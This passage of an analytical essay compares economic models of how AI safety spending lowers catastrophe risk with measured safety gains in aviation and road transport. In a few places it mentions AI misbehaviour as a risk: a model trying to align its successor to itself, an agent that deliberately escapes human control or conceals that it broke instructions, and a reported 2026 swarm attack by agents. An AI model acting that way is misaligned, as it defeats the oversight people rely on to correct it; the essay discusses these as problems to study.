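Gan's formulas can produce either answer. If a lab pauses at the start of the takeoff period and keeps safety at 5 percent of compute, it needs almost four years to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 5 percent. No pause at that share of compute gets the probability below about 2.7 percent, because the existing model remains dangerous while the research goes on. If the lab puts all its compute into safety during the pause, it reaches 5 percent in 15 months. The difference comes entirely from the assumed formula for y(s).

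Both calculations also assume that researchers keep learning at the same rate from the same model for the whole pause. Amodei's own argument about 2023 gives a reason to doubt this, because it implies that the models available at any time limit what researchers can learn. If researchers run out of useful experiments after a year, the remaining time and money will achieve much less than Gan's formulas predict.

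## Effectiveness figures taken from expert judgement

Nobody can observe how fast research or spending lowers the risk, so modellers who want a realistic value have to base it on someone's judgement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took theirs from Shulman and Thornley, and Gan relied on the AI Futures Project. Neither original judgement was about AI safety spending alone.

### A package mostly about pandemics

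Shulman and Thornley expect a package costing less than $400 billion to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Very little of the spending they list concerns AI.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, including protective equipment and prototype vaccines | $176 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
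| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, of which 94 percent goes to pandemics and 3 percent to AI. The nuclear measures cost little because many of them are decisions, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert or keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

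AI accounts for a much larger share of the risk than of the spending. Shulman and Thornley start from guesses that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. The combined risk is 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if every decade is equally dangerous. AI alone accounts for about 1.05 percent a decade.

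The chapter does not divide the 0.1 points among the three dangers. They could all come from the pandemic and nuclear measures, in which case the $10 billion for AI achieves nothing, or all from the AI spending, in which case it removes almost a tenth of the AI risk. The estimate therefore provides almost no information about how well AI safety spending works.

Shulman and Thornley admit that a full defence of the figure would not fit in their chapter, and they rely mainly on the thought experiment about 1 in 1,000 worlds. Their strongest evidence is about smaller pandemics. Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such an outbreak from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. This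 is a good argument for those measures, but it depends on the record of past pandemics. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about how the measures would affect the risk of nuclear war. They explain why the danger from AI is serious and what research a government could fund, but they do not estimate how much that research would help.

### From 0.1 points to an elasticity of 86.7

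Trammell and Aschenbrenner need a value for β, the percentage by which the hazard falls when people consume 1 percent less. The mixed package suits their model better than it would suit a model of AI alone, because theirs covers dangerous technology in general. They derive β in three steps in an appendix.

The first is to express the benefit as a proportion. A cut of 0.1 points from 1.85 percent removes 5.4 percent of the risk, which multiplies it by 0.946. Next they do the same for the cost. The world consumes about $72.5 trillion a year. With growth of 2 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent, ten years of consumption have a present value of about $626 trillion. Giving up $400 billion is 0.064 percent of that, and multiplies consumption by 0.99936. Finally, they ask which β turns the second number into the first:

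0.99936^β = 0.946, so β = ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936) ≈ 86.7.

This is a minimum, because Shulman and Thornley said "at least" 0.1 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make β about 490.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the exercise "tells us nothing" about whether a constant-elasticity curve is reasonable in general. They have only one point on the curve, at 0.064 percent of consumption, and many different curves could pass through it.

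Their one conclusion about the shape is that returns must diminish somewhere. If each further dollar reduced the hazard as much as each of the first 400 billion, giving up 1.2 percent of consumption would remove the entire hazard, and no spending can remove more than that. They think this conclusion holds even if the estimate is wrong by up to a factor of 1,000. But on their figures, it holds only if the estimate is less than about 85 times too high. If the package were 1,000 times weaker, 0.064 percent of consumption would remove only 0.005 percent of the hazard, and returns could keep increasing at every level of spending.

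The main simulation in the same paper uses a β of 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this value "for clarity in illustration", not as an estimate of how well safety spending works. They wanted the hazard on their graph to start falling after about a century and then change at a visible rate.

The choice of β strongly affects the best safety budget. With β at 2, the planner in the simulation spends nothing on safety until about 2049. If β is 86.7 and everything else is unchanged, solving the simulation's condition for the best budget shows the planner already spending in 1949. By 2024 the planner gives up about 3.5 percent of potential consumption, which removes about 95 percent of the hazard. With β at 490, the best budget in 2024 is only about 1 percent, because so little hazard remains after spending that much.

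### How the level of risk affects the estimate

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they rely only on the proportion of the risk that the package removes, and take no view on how large the risk is. This is hard because Shulman and Thornley stated their judgement in percentage points. If the package removes 0.1 points, β is about 32 when the risk is 5 percent and about 350 when it is 0.5 percent. So Ord's guesses about the level of risk affect β as much as the judgement about the package does.

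Other forecasters put the risk much lower. In 2022, more than 200 people, including domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), spent four months making forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports a forecast of 0.85 percent for a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2030, and 0.01 percent for human extinction by the same date. The probability of an event that kills 5 billion people would lie between the two. On these forecasts, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would have to remove at least a ninth of the risk, and might be more than the whole of it. The 1-in-1,000 standard is therefore easy to meet only for someone who already thinks the risk is fairly high.

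The forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Even at the time, the groups disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, again meaning one that kills more than 10 percent of people. Superforecasters put it at 0.73 percent and domain experts at 5 percent.

These forecasts estimate the size of the risk, but a risk-reduction function also requires an estimate of how the risk changes with spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the forecasts to calculate the value of reducing the risk. At $7 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate, a 1 percent relative reduction in the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the US government, or about $300 million a year. For comparison, the post cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing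 AI risk in 2020, but says nobody knows how much that spending reduced the risk.

A commenter on the post recalled someone being comfortable with a price of about $100 million for a 0.01 percent cut in existential risk. If that means 0.01 percentage points, it is 400 times cheaper than Shulman and Thornley's minimum estimate, which works out at $40 billion per 0.01 points. If it means a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, it is only about seven times cheaper. A vaguely remembered remark is poor evidence for either price, but it shows how easily informal estimates lose their units. The commenter had never seen such a calculation used to justify a grant.

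To learn how the risk of catastrophe depends on safety spending, a survey would have to ask each expert for several forecasts, such as the risk if spending stays where it is, if it grows tenfold and if it reaches 1 percent of GDP. The answers would still be guesses, but comparing them would show how much each expert expects extra spending to reduce the risk.

### From 75 and 40 percent to 8.3 percent a month

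The AI Futures Project comes closer to an effectiveness figure, because it estimates the risk under two policies. It puts the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if an AI takeoff proceeds at full speed, and at about 40 percent under a regime of safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In this proposal, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would cap it.

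The numbers were not meant to be relied on heavily. The post presents them "for the sake of example", as what imaginary risk assessors might conclude, after its writers say they are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to align AI. The AI Futures Project had spent less than a week on its proposals and called them tentative.

Gan converts the two probabilities into a monthly rate of learning. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386 and a 40 percent probability to 0.511, so the regime removes 63 percent of the hazard. Calculating a monthly rate also requires the number of months of extra research the regime provides, which the post doesn't give. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share and total compute stays constant. After the pause, development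 follows the same path as at full speed. The pause length matches the post's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The pause itself adds about 0.018 of hazard, because the existing model stays in use. That leaves 0.493 for the period after the pause, so twelve months of research must reduce later hazard to 35.6 percent of the original 1.386. If each month has the same proportional effect, it multiplies later hazard by the twelfth root of 0.356, or 0.917, which is a reduction of 8.3 percent.

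Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the choice of a pause. The AI Futures Project favours safety cases partly because they would do more than slow companies down. Companies would have reasons to withdraw a model they caught trying to align its successor to itself, to monitor their agents more closely, and to choose safer but less efficient designs. These steps lower the risk without anyone learning anything new. A safety-case regime would also put most of the delay late in takeoff, when extra time should be most valuable according to the post, whereas Gan puts all of it at the beginning.

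The next table repeats the calculation for other interpretations of the same example. In the row where half of the improvement is attributed to research, research and better practice each reduce the hazard by the same proportion.

| Reading of the safety-case regime | Later hazard removed per month of research |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause, risk falls to 40% | 8.3% |
| 6-month pause, risk falls to 40% | 15.6% |
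| 24-month pause, risk falls to 40% | 4.4% |
| 12-month pause, risk falls to 20% | 14.5% |
| 12-month pause, risk falls to 60% | 3.6% |
| 12-month pause, risk falls to 40%, research gets half the credit | 4.3% |

The post also gives a monthly figure, but it is too imprecise to settle which reading is right. According to the post, with three frontier companies the 40 percent works out at roughly 1 percent a month for each. At exactly 1 percent a month each, three companies would reach a total hazard of 0.511 in about 17 months. Gan's reading makes takeoff last 30 months, which gives 0.57 percent a month for each company, and "roughly 1 percent" could cover either rate.

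The level of risk matters much less here than in the calculation of β, because Gan's rate depends on the proportion of the hazard that the regime removes. A fall from 10 percent to 3.8 percent would give the same 8.3 percent a month. This helps because many people would reject the 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are lower still. Gan says that the numbers in the whole scenario show what the example implies and "are not estimates".

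### Three assumptions on one scale

The three main assumptions about spending look very different, but each implies how much the risk would fall if society spent 1 percent of its output on safety every year for a decade.

In Jones's model, spending 1 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years adds up to a tenth of one year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, so a tenth of that spending eliminates 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 6.7 percent, of the removable risk. Only half of the risk is removable, so total risk falls by 3.3 percent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, total risk falls by a fraction 1 − 0.99^β.

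| Assumption | Where the number comes from | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, β = 2 | Chosen to make a graph clear | 2.0% |
| Jones, baseline | Guesses of one half for two unknown fractions | 3.3% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, β = 86.7 | Shulman and Thornley's minimum of 0.1 points | 58% |
| The same curve, β = 490 | Shulman and Thornley's best guess of 0.5 points | 99% |

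The last row is hard to believe. It implies that spending 1 percent of consumption would nearly eliminate the risk of catastrophe from technology. Shulman and Thornley were judging particular measures costing $400 billion and did not make this claim. One percent of the world's consumption over a decade is about sixteen times as much. A government would presumably fund the best measures first, so the rest of the money would reduce the risk by less per dollar, and nobody has listed the measures it would pay for.

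The 58 percent figure has the same weakness. Suppose the package does remove 5.4 percent of the risk. If it contains every measure worth buying, spending sixteen times as much still removes only 5.4 percent. If the curve is exponential, as in Jones's model, and half the risk is removable, the larger budget removes about 42 percent. All three figures are consistent with the only judgement anyone made.

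The estimate of β also depends on what the spending is divided by. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the $400 billion with the consumption of the whole world, although the package is a proposal for the US government. Measured against ten years of US GDP, the spending is 0.13 percent of output, β is about 43, and spending 1 percent of GDP removes 35 percent of the risk.

A comparison at $400 billion is fairer, because Shulman and Thornley made a judgement about that sum. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much removes about 0.45 percent of the risk, a twelfth of Shulman and Thornley's minimum. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in effectiveness, since Jones considers only AI, while Shulman and Thornley also include vaccines and pathogen monitoring, which may work better than anything yet available for AI, but the rest comes from different guesses.

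Gan's assumption can't be applied at this scale, because 1 percent of US GDP is more than four times the compute bill of three companies the size of Anthropic. For a rough comparison with a smaller budget, suppose those companies raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent during takeoff, at customers' expense. If compute grows as Gan assumes and its price stays the same, this costs about $17 billion over 18 months. In the model, the increase lowers the cumulative hazard by 24 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent.

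That is more than four times the minimum proportional reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect, for less than a twentieth of the money. But it depends on the assumption that half of all safety learning comes from dedicated compute. The same $17 billion lowers the hazard by about 5 percent if the true share is a tenth, and by about 43 percent if all of the learning comes from dedicated compute.

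### How many independent judgements there are

The 0.1 points, the β of 86.7, the β of 2, Jones's one half and Gan's 8.3 percent amount to fewer than five separate estimates. The β of 86.7 is the 0.1 points in different units, and it also depends on Ord's guesses about the level of risk. The β of 2 is not an estimate. The 8.3 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's example and Gan's choice of a pause.

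That leaves three judgements about effectiveness. Only Shulman and Thornley put theirs forward as a considered estimate, and it has the least to do with AI. The judgements are also less independent than they seem from being published separately, because the researchers did not work in isolation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for example, thank both Ord and Jones for comments on their paper. Such exchanges are normal and useful in a small field.

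The closeness of the 2.0 and 3.3 percent figures is not good evidence that the true answer is around 3 percent. One results from a choice made to keep a graph readable, and the other from setting two unknown fractions at their midpoints. The span from 2 to 58 percent is not a reliable range of uncertainty either, because nobody chose its ends as the lowest and highest plausible values. The true effect of spending 1 percent of GDP on AI safety could be smaller than any figure in the table, and the risk could rise if the research also speeds up dangerous capabilities.

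## Evidence from aviation and road safety

Planes and cars crash often enough for researchers to count deaths before and after a safety measure, and regulators publish what many of the measures cost. These records measure how much safety spending reduces risk, which AI modellers have had to guess, so modellers might borrow a figure from them.

### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett of MIT measures the danger of flying by the number of passenger boardings worldwide per passenger death, counting both accidents and deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the results of an update he wrote with Jan Reig Torra. The table converts these results into deaths per billion boardings and compares them with an exponential curve.

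| Period | Boardings per death | Deaths per billion boardings | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 2,860 | 3,110 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1,330 | 1,430 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 770 | 660 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 | 306 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 127 | 141 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 73 | 79 |

The curve is the best straight-line fit to the logarithms of the six death rates:

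deaths per billion boardings = 3,110 · e^(−0.077t),

where t is the number of years since the middle of the first period. On this curve the risk falls by 7.4 percent a year and halves every nine years. Its worst miss, for 1998–2007, is 21 percent.

Barnett remarks that no irreducible level of risk has appeared so far, though people might expect one. Flying became 39 times safer, so at least 97 percent of the original risk was removable. Jones assumed that half of the risk from AI is removable. The same guess about flying in 1972 would have been far too low, but aviation data can't be used to correct the guess about AI.

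More recent death rates lie above the curve. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports 65 deaths per billion passengers in 2024 and 78 in 2025, where the curve gives 58 and 54. Single years vary a lot because one crash of a large aircraft can change the total. On ICAO's count, deaths rose in 2025 even though fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a steadier five-year figure from the airline association IATA of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade ago. The rate therefore improved by about 4.6 percent a year, so progress may have slowed, although IATA counts accidents and Barnett counts deaths.

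The curve shows risk over time, but we have no matching series for spending, so we can't calculate an elasticity from it. If the world's spending on aviation safety grew by 5 percent a year and caused the whole fall in risk, the elasticity would be about 1.6. If spending grew by 2 percent a year, the elasticity would be 3.9. Both figures would halve if half of the improvement came from something other than safety spending, such as more reliable engines that airlines bought to save money. Barnett credits better technology, training and the work of regulators, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

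In Barnett's comparison of countries, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings in the two safest groups in 2018–2022. In the third group the rate was 36.5 times higher, or about one death per 2.2 million boardings, which is worse than the world average twenty years earlier. Airlines in the third group could in principle draw on much of the same stock of safety ideas, in Aschenbrenner's terms, but they get far less protection from it. This suggests that published safety research would not by itself make every AI company equally safe.

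### Learning from accidents and near misses

After a crash, investigators work out the causes, and regulators and manufacturers try to remove those causes from every similar aircraft and airport. In 2025 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new safety recommendations.

Investigators can also study many failures that killed nobody. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 airliner accidents worldwide. About a dozen were fatal, according to a summary in the magazine Airways, or about one for every seven non-fatal accidents.

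An invented example shows why non-fatal failures matter. Suppose an industry starts with ten common faults, each causing one accident a year, and a thousand rare faults, each causing one accident a century. Together they cause 20 accidents a year. If engineers fix each fault after its first accident, the common faults are nearly gone after five years, but the rare ones still cause 9.5 accidents a year. After fifty years they still cause six a year. Now suppose each fault also produces a hundred harmless incidents for every accident, and engineers fix it after its first incident or accident. After five years, accidents happen about once every fifteen years.

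US aviation made a similar change. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the US regulator moved from examining accidents to looking for risks before anyone gets hurt. It does this partly through schemes that let pilots, mechanics and controllers report honest mistakes without punishment. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. Their account revealed that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, which could have misled other crews.

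Safety devices also need this kind of attention. Terrain warning systems alert pilots flying too close to the ground, but some alerts seemed wrong or overcautious, and pilots were becoming less responsive to them. Data shared by airlines helped analysts find the cause, and reported nuisance alerts fell after two changes.

But a lesson prevents accidents only if someone acts on it in time. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), published by the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called the collision "100 percent preventable" and said that the agency had already issued recommendations that applied to it. The NTSB then issued 50 more. After the collision, the FAA (2026) looked nationwide for other places where helicopters and planes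 share airspace. Near Burbank, California, it lowered one airport's traffic pattern by 200 feet, and preliminary data showed fewer collision alerts for planes arriving at the neighbouring airport.

### What $540 million bought

The clearest spending figures come from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed in 1997. US airlines had recently had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people. A White House commission wanted the fatal accident rate cut by 80 percent within ten years.

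Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst who took part, explains the method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's first team studied ten accidents in which pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. It set out each accident as a chain of events, looked for mistakes and omissions along the chain, proposed 106 remedies, and scored each for effectiveness. A second team considered whether the remedies were practical and affordable. Other teams did the same for other kinds of accident. Together, the teams proposed more than 900 remedies, which CAST reduced to a plan of 70 safety projects.

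To estimate the benefit, analysts reviewed past accidents, weighted each by its severity, and judged how much each project would have reduced its risk. By this estimate, CAST had removed 73 percent of the risk of fatal accidents by 2007. The plan cost $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year. CAST expected it to lower the cost of accidents by more than $670 million a year, so each dollar would save about $16.

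The 73 percent estimate comes from a model, and CAST was assessing its own work, but the accident record is at least consistent with it. According to the FAA, the fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008.

CAST was not responsible for all of that fall, which the FAA attributes to CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The team also began its work just after an unusually bad run of crashes, so some improvement was likely whatever it did. Worldwide, the risk per boarding also fell, and in 1998–2007 it was 48 percent of its level in the previous decade. If the US risk had fallen only as much, about 48 percent of it would have remained, but only 17 percent did. Factors particular to the United States therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the risk that would have been left. CAST may have been the largest of these factors, but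 they also include luck and other US policies. The comparison is rough, since the two series measure risk differently, and it may understate CAST's effect because other countries adopted many of its projects.

CAST also found sharply diminishing returns. Matthews writes that the recommendations it rejected would have been prohibitively expensive and added little safety. Returns always diminish when a planner funds the best projects first, provided the planner can tell which projects are best. CAST could, because it had detailed records of what had caused fatal accidents. The $540 million also came on top of what airlines and governments already spent on maintenance, training, air traffic control and inspection. The 16 to 1 return came from a well-chosen addition to a mature system, so it is a poor guide to the return on AI safety spending as a whole.

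### What vehicle standards cost per life

Far more people die on roads than in planes. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an official estimate of 36,640 US road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for US vehicles. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that the technology cost $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, counting both higher vehicle prices and the fuel burned to carry the extra weight. That is about $1.2 million for each death prevented, without counting the 49 million injuries prevented.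 If preventing a death is worth around $10 million, the benefits were about eight times the cost.

NHTSA estimated those 860,000 prevented deaths by measuring how well each technology works in real crashes, then modelling how many more people would have died without it. Simons and colleagues also separate technology that manufacturers chose to install from technology that the study attributes to legal requirements. The requirements account for 56 percent of the cost and 63 percent of the net benefit. This division is partly a matter of judgement, and several organisations can claim credit for the same lives. The IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to its crash tests, which the law does not require, saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024.

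Americans became much more likely to wear seat belts over the period, which made the belts already in their cars more useful. Simons and colleagues count the resulting benefits but leave out the cost of the publicity campaigns that encouraged people to buckle up. AI safety figures could have the same fault if they included the cost of inventing a safeguard but not the cost of getting companies to use it.

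### Electronic stability control, from study to price

Electronic stability control shows how good the evidence for a single safety measure can be. It helps the driver keep control when a car begins to skid by braking individual wheels or reducing engine power. Drivers who buy it may be more careful than those who don't, so simply comparing cars with and without it could mislead.

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared vehicles of the same model from just before and just after the manufacturer added stability control. The study covered 59 car models and 54 models of pickup truck, SUV and van, using up to three model years on each side of the change. To allow for how much people drove each version, Kahane used fatal crashes that stability control could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary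 car.

In the data, cars without the system had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 of these control crashes, a ratio of 0.246. Cars with it had 98 rollovers and 986 control crashes, a ratio of 0.099, which is 60 percent lower (with a 95 percent confidence range of 49 to 68 percent). Kahane left out models that had gained rollover airbags at the same time, since these would have confused the result.

The effect was 74 percent for trucks, SUVs and vans. It was smaller for other single-vehicle crashes (31 percent for cars and 45 percent for the larger vehicles) and for crashes with other vehicles in which the driver was at fault (16 percent). Even these results took time to establish. An earlier NHTSA study had found a 47 percent reduction in cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects, which Kahane considers implausibly high and attributes to a lack of data.

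Before requiring electronic stability control in new vehicles, NHTSA estimated in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) that 71 percent of them would have it by 2011 anyway, so the rule would add it only to the other 29 percent. Equipping those would cost $985 million a year. Once every vehicle on the road had the system, the rule would save between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year, at a cost of $389,000 to $637,000 per life.

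The official figure is lower because NHTSA subtracts what preventing crashes saves on repairs and traffic delays, and counts prevented injuries as fractions of a life. After these adjustments and discounting, the cost was $180,000 to $448,000 per equivalent life saved. At the time, NHTSA valued preventing a death at $3.75 million.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) saved an estimated 1,144 lives* (2014) covers 2012, when many older vehicles still lacked the system. Its estimate includes vehicles whose makers would have installed the system without a rule, so it doesn't directly test the forecast. But Kahane's results leave little doubt that the technology works. They required thousands of fatal crashes, nearly identical vehicles with and without the safeguard, and a type of crash that the safeguard does not affect, and researchers have no equivalent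 of these for AI catastrophe.

### Do drivers cancel the gains?

In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety regulation had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would be 20 percent higher without the legally required devices, but Peltzman held that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and that the resulting offset to the devices' benefit was "virtually complete". The data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased.

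If Peltzman was right, an engineer's estimate of how well a safeguard works is a very poor guide to how much risk it removes in use. Researchers have disagreed about his claim since he made it.

| Study | Finding on drivers' response |
|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | Cancels virtually all of the gain |
| Crandall and Graham, 1984 | Real, but much smaller than the engineering gain |
| Garbacz, 1985 | Little or no response |
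| Chirinko and Harper, 1992 | Important, but imprecisely estimated |
| Winston and colleagues, 2006 | Airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries |

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in national trends, but the engineering effect appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and got nearly the opposite result. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, again found a sizeable offset and expected requirements for seat belts and similar devices,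 combined with higher speed limits, to have only a modest net effect on deaths.

Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most of the tests used national or state totals, in which many things change at once. Their own study found no significant effect, which is closer to Peltzman's result but is weaker evidence than showing that there was no effect.

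The stability control study is a better test, though of only one device, because it counts real crashes and so includes the effect of any extra risks that drivers took. Rollovers fell by 60 percent, so extra risk-taking cannot have cancelled out the whole benefit. Kahane also found no clear rise in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists; the estimate for all vehicles together was an increase of 4.7 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Stability control may be a favourable case, though, because drivers often don't notice it working.

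People who gain a lot from speed may respond to safety improvements by taking more additional risk than others do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Recklessness increased more when a change made crashes easier to survive. AI companies also compete on speed, so they may respond more like Formula One drivers than like commuters.

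The evidence on ordinary drivers fits a partial offset better than a complete one. A risk-reduction function for AI should also allow for a partial offset. If a safeguard would remove 20 percent of the risk with companies' behaviour unchanged, but their responses cancel half of that, it removes only 10 percent, and the money spent on it achieves half as much.

### Five hundred prices for a year of life

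Even without offsets, there would be no single rate of return to apply to AI. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tammy Tengs, John Graham et al., 1995) compiles published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and converts them all to net cost per year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
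| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. At the median cost in each category, a billion dollars saves about 53,000 years of life through medical care and about 360 through control of toxic substances. Analysts had considered all of these measures for the same country. An economist could justify almost any AI safety budget by choosing one of them as a model.

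The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objects in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that the list misrepresents what Americans actually paid for. Nine of the ten most expensive measures concerned toxic substances, and no agency ever implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, was never formally proposed. Some measures appear more than once because different analysts had studied them. The comparison also leaves out benefits other than lives saved, which matters most for environmental rules.

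These objections seriously weaken Tengs and Graham's later claim that the country could save 60,000 more lives a year by moving money between programmes. They weaken the point about variation less, because a measure's estimated cost per year of life saved doesn't depend on whether anyone adopted it. They also show that regulators avoided many of the worst purchases, often because someone had estimated that the costs exceeded the benefits. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for most AI safety work, so a large AI safety budget could include the equivalent of the chloroform rule without anyone noticing.

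### What AI would need to follow the aviation curve

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Aviation took about 13 months to achieve the same reduction, based on the curve fitted to Barnett's figures. If AI safety improved only at aviation's pace, the hazard would fall by 11 percent over Gan's 18-month takeoff period, rather than the 79 percent in Gan's scenario. AI researchers may well learn faster, since they can rerun a failed experiment in minutes and have AI systems to help them. But Gan's assumption requires them to learn about thirteen times as fast as aviation did, and aviation is one of the most successful safety efforts in history.

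Even aviation's slower pace was possible only because society survived each failure. The worst crash kills a few hundred people, and others can investigate it. An AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the cause, so researchers have to learn from smaller failures. That works only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. A near miss between two planes differs from a collision mainly by luck, but an AI agent that carelessly deletes the wrong files may teach researchers little about one that deliberately escapes human control.

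Lessons also have to stay valid as the technology changes. Airliners of one type fly for decades, so a fix made after one accident protects passengers for a long time, but the best AI systems change within months. If AI developers learned at aviation's yearly pace but replaced their models every year and lost half of their accumulated safety knowledge each time, that knowledge would soon stop growing. The hazard would never fall by more than about 14 percent, compared with the 97 percent fall in aviation's risk.

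One advantage of AI is that a developer running a model on its own servers can correct every copy almost at once, whereas stability control reached the roads only as people replaced their cars. But a faulty correction would spread just as quickly.

Finally, people have to report failures and share what they learn. Airways notes that even in aviation, investigators had released final reports for only about 58 percent of the airline accidents of 2020 to 2024, and 41 percent of the fatal ones. AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy, because a full account of a failure can reveal how a model works or drive away customers. An AI agent that deliberately broke its instructions may also try to conceal what it did, whereas a pilot who lands on a taxiway can explain what went wrong.

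The incidents that AI companies made public in 2026 show both the promise and the difficulty of learning from failures as aviation does. The swarm attack by OpenAI's agents, which helped prompt Amodei's essay, did not end in catastrophe, and it let researchers see such misbehaviour in practice. But an investigation must also explain why the agents acted as they did. Engineers could trace the taxiway landing to a flooded electrical box, whereas researchers still understand very little of what happens inside an AI model. They may be able to train the behaviour away without knowing whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to behave well in similar situations.

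Counting such reports doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer, either. The number could rise because agents are more dangerous, because companies run more of them, or because monitoring has improved. Barnett accounts for growth in air travel by dividing deaths by boardings, and deaths in plane crashes are hard to overlook. For a comparable series on AI, companies would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and publish how many tasks their agents carried out and how closely those agents were monitored. Analysts could then compare spending with how quickly the rate of serious incidents falls. They would still have to assume that the risk of catastrophe falls with that rate.

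## Evidence from nuclear power

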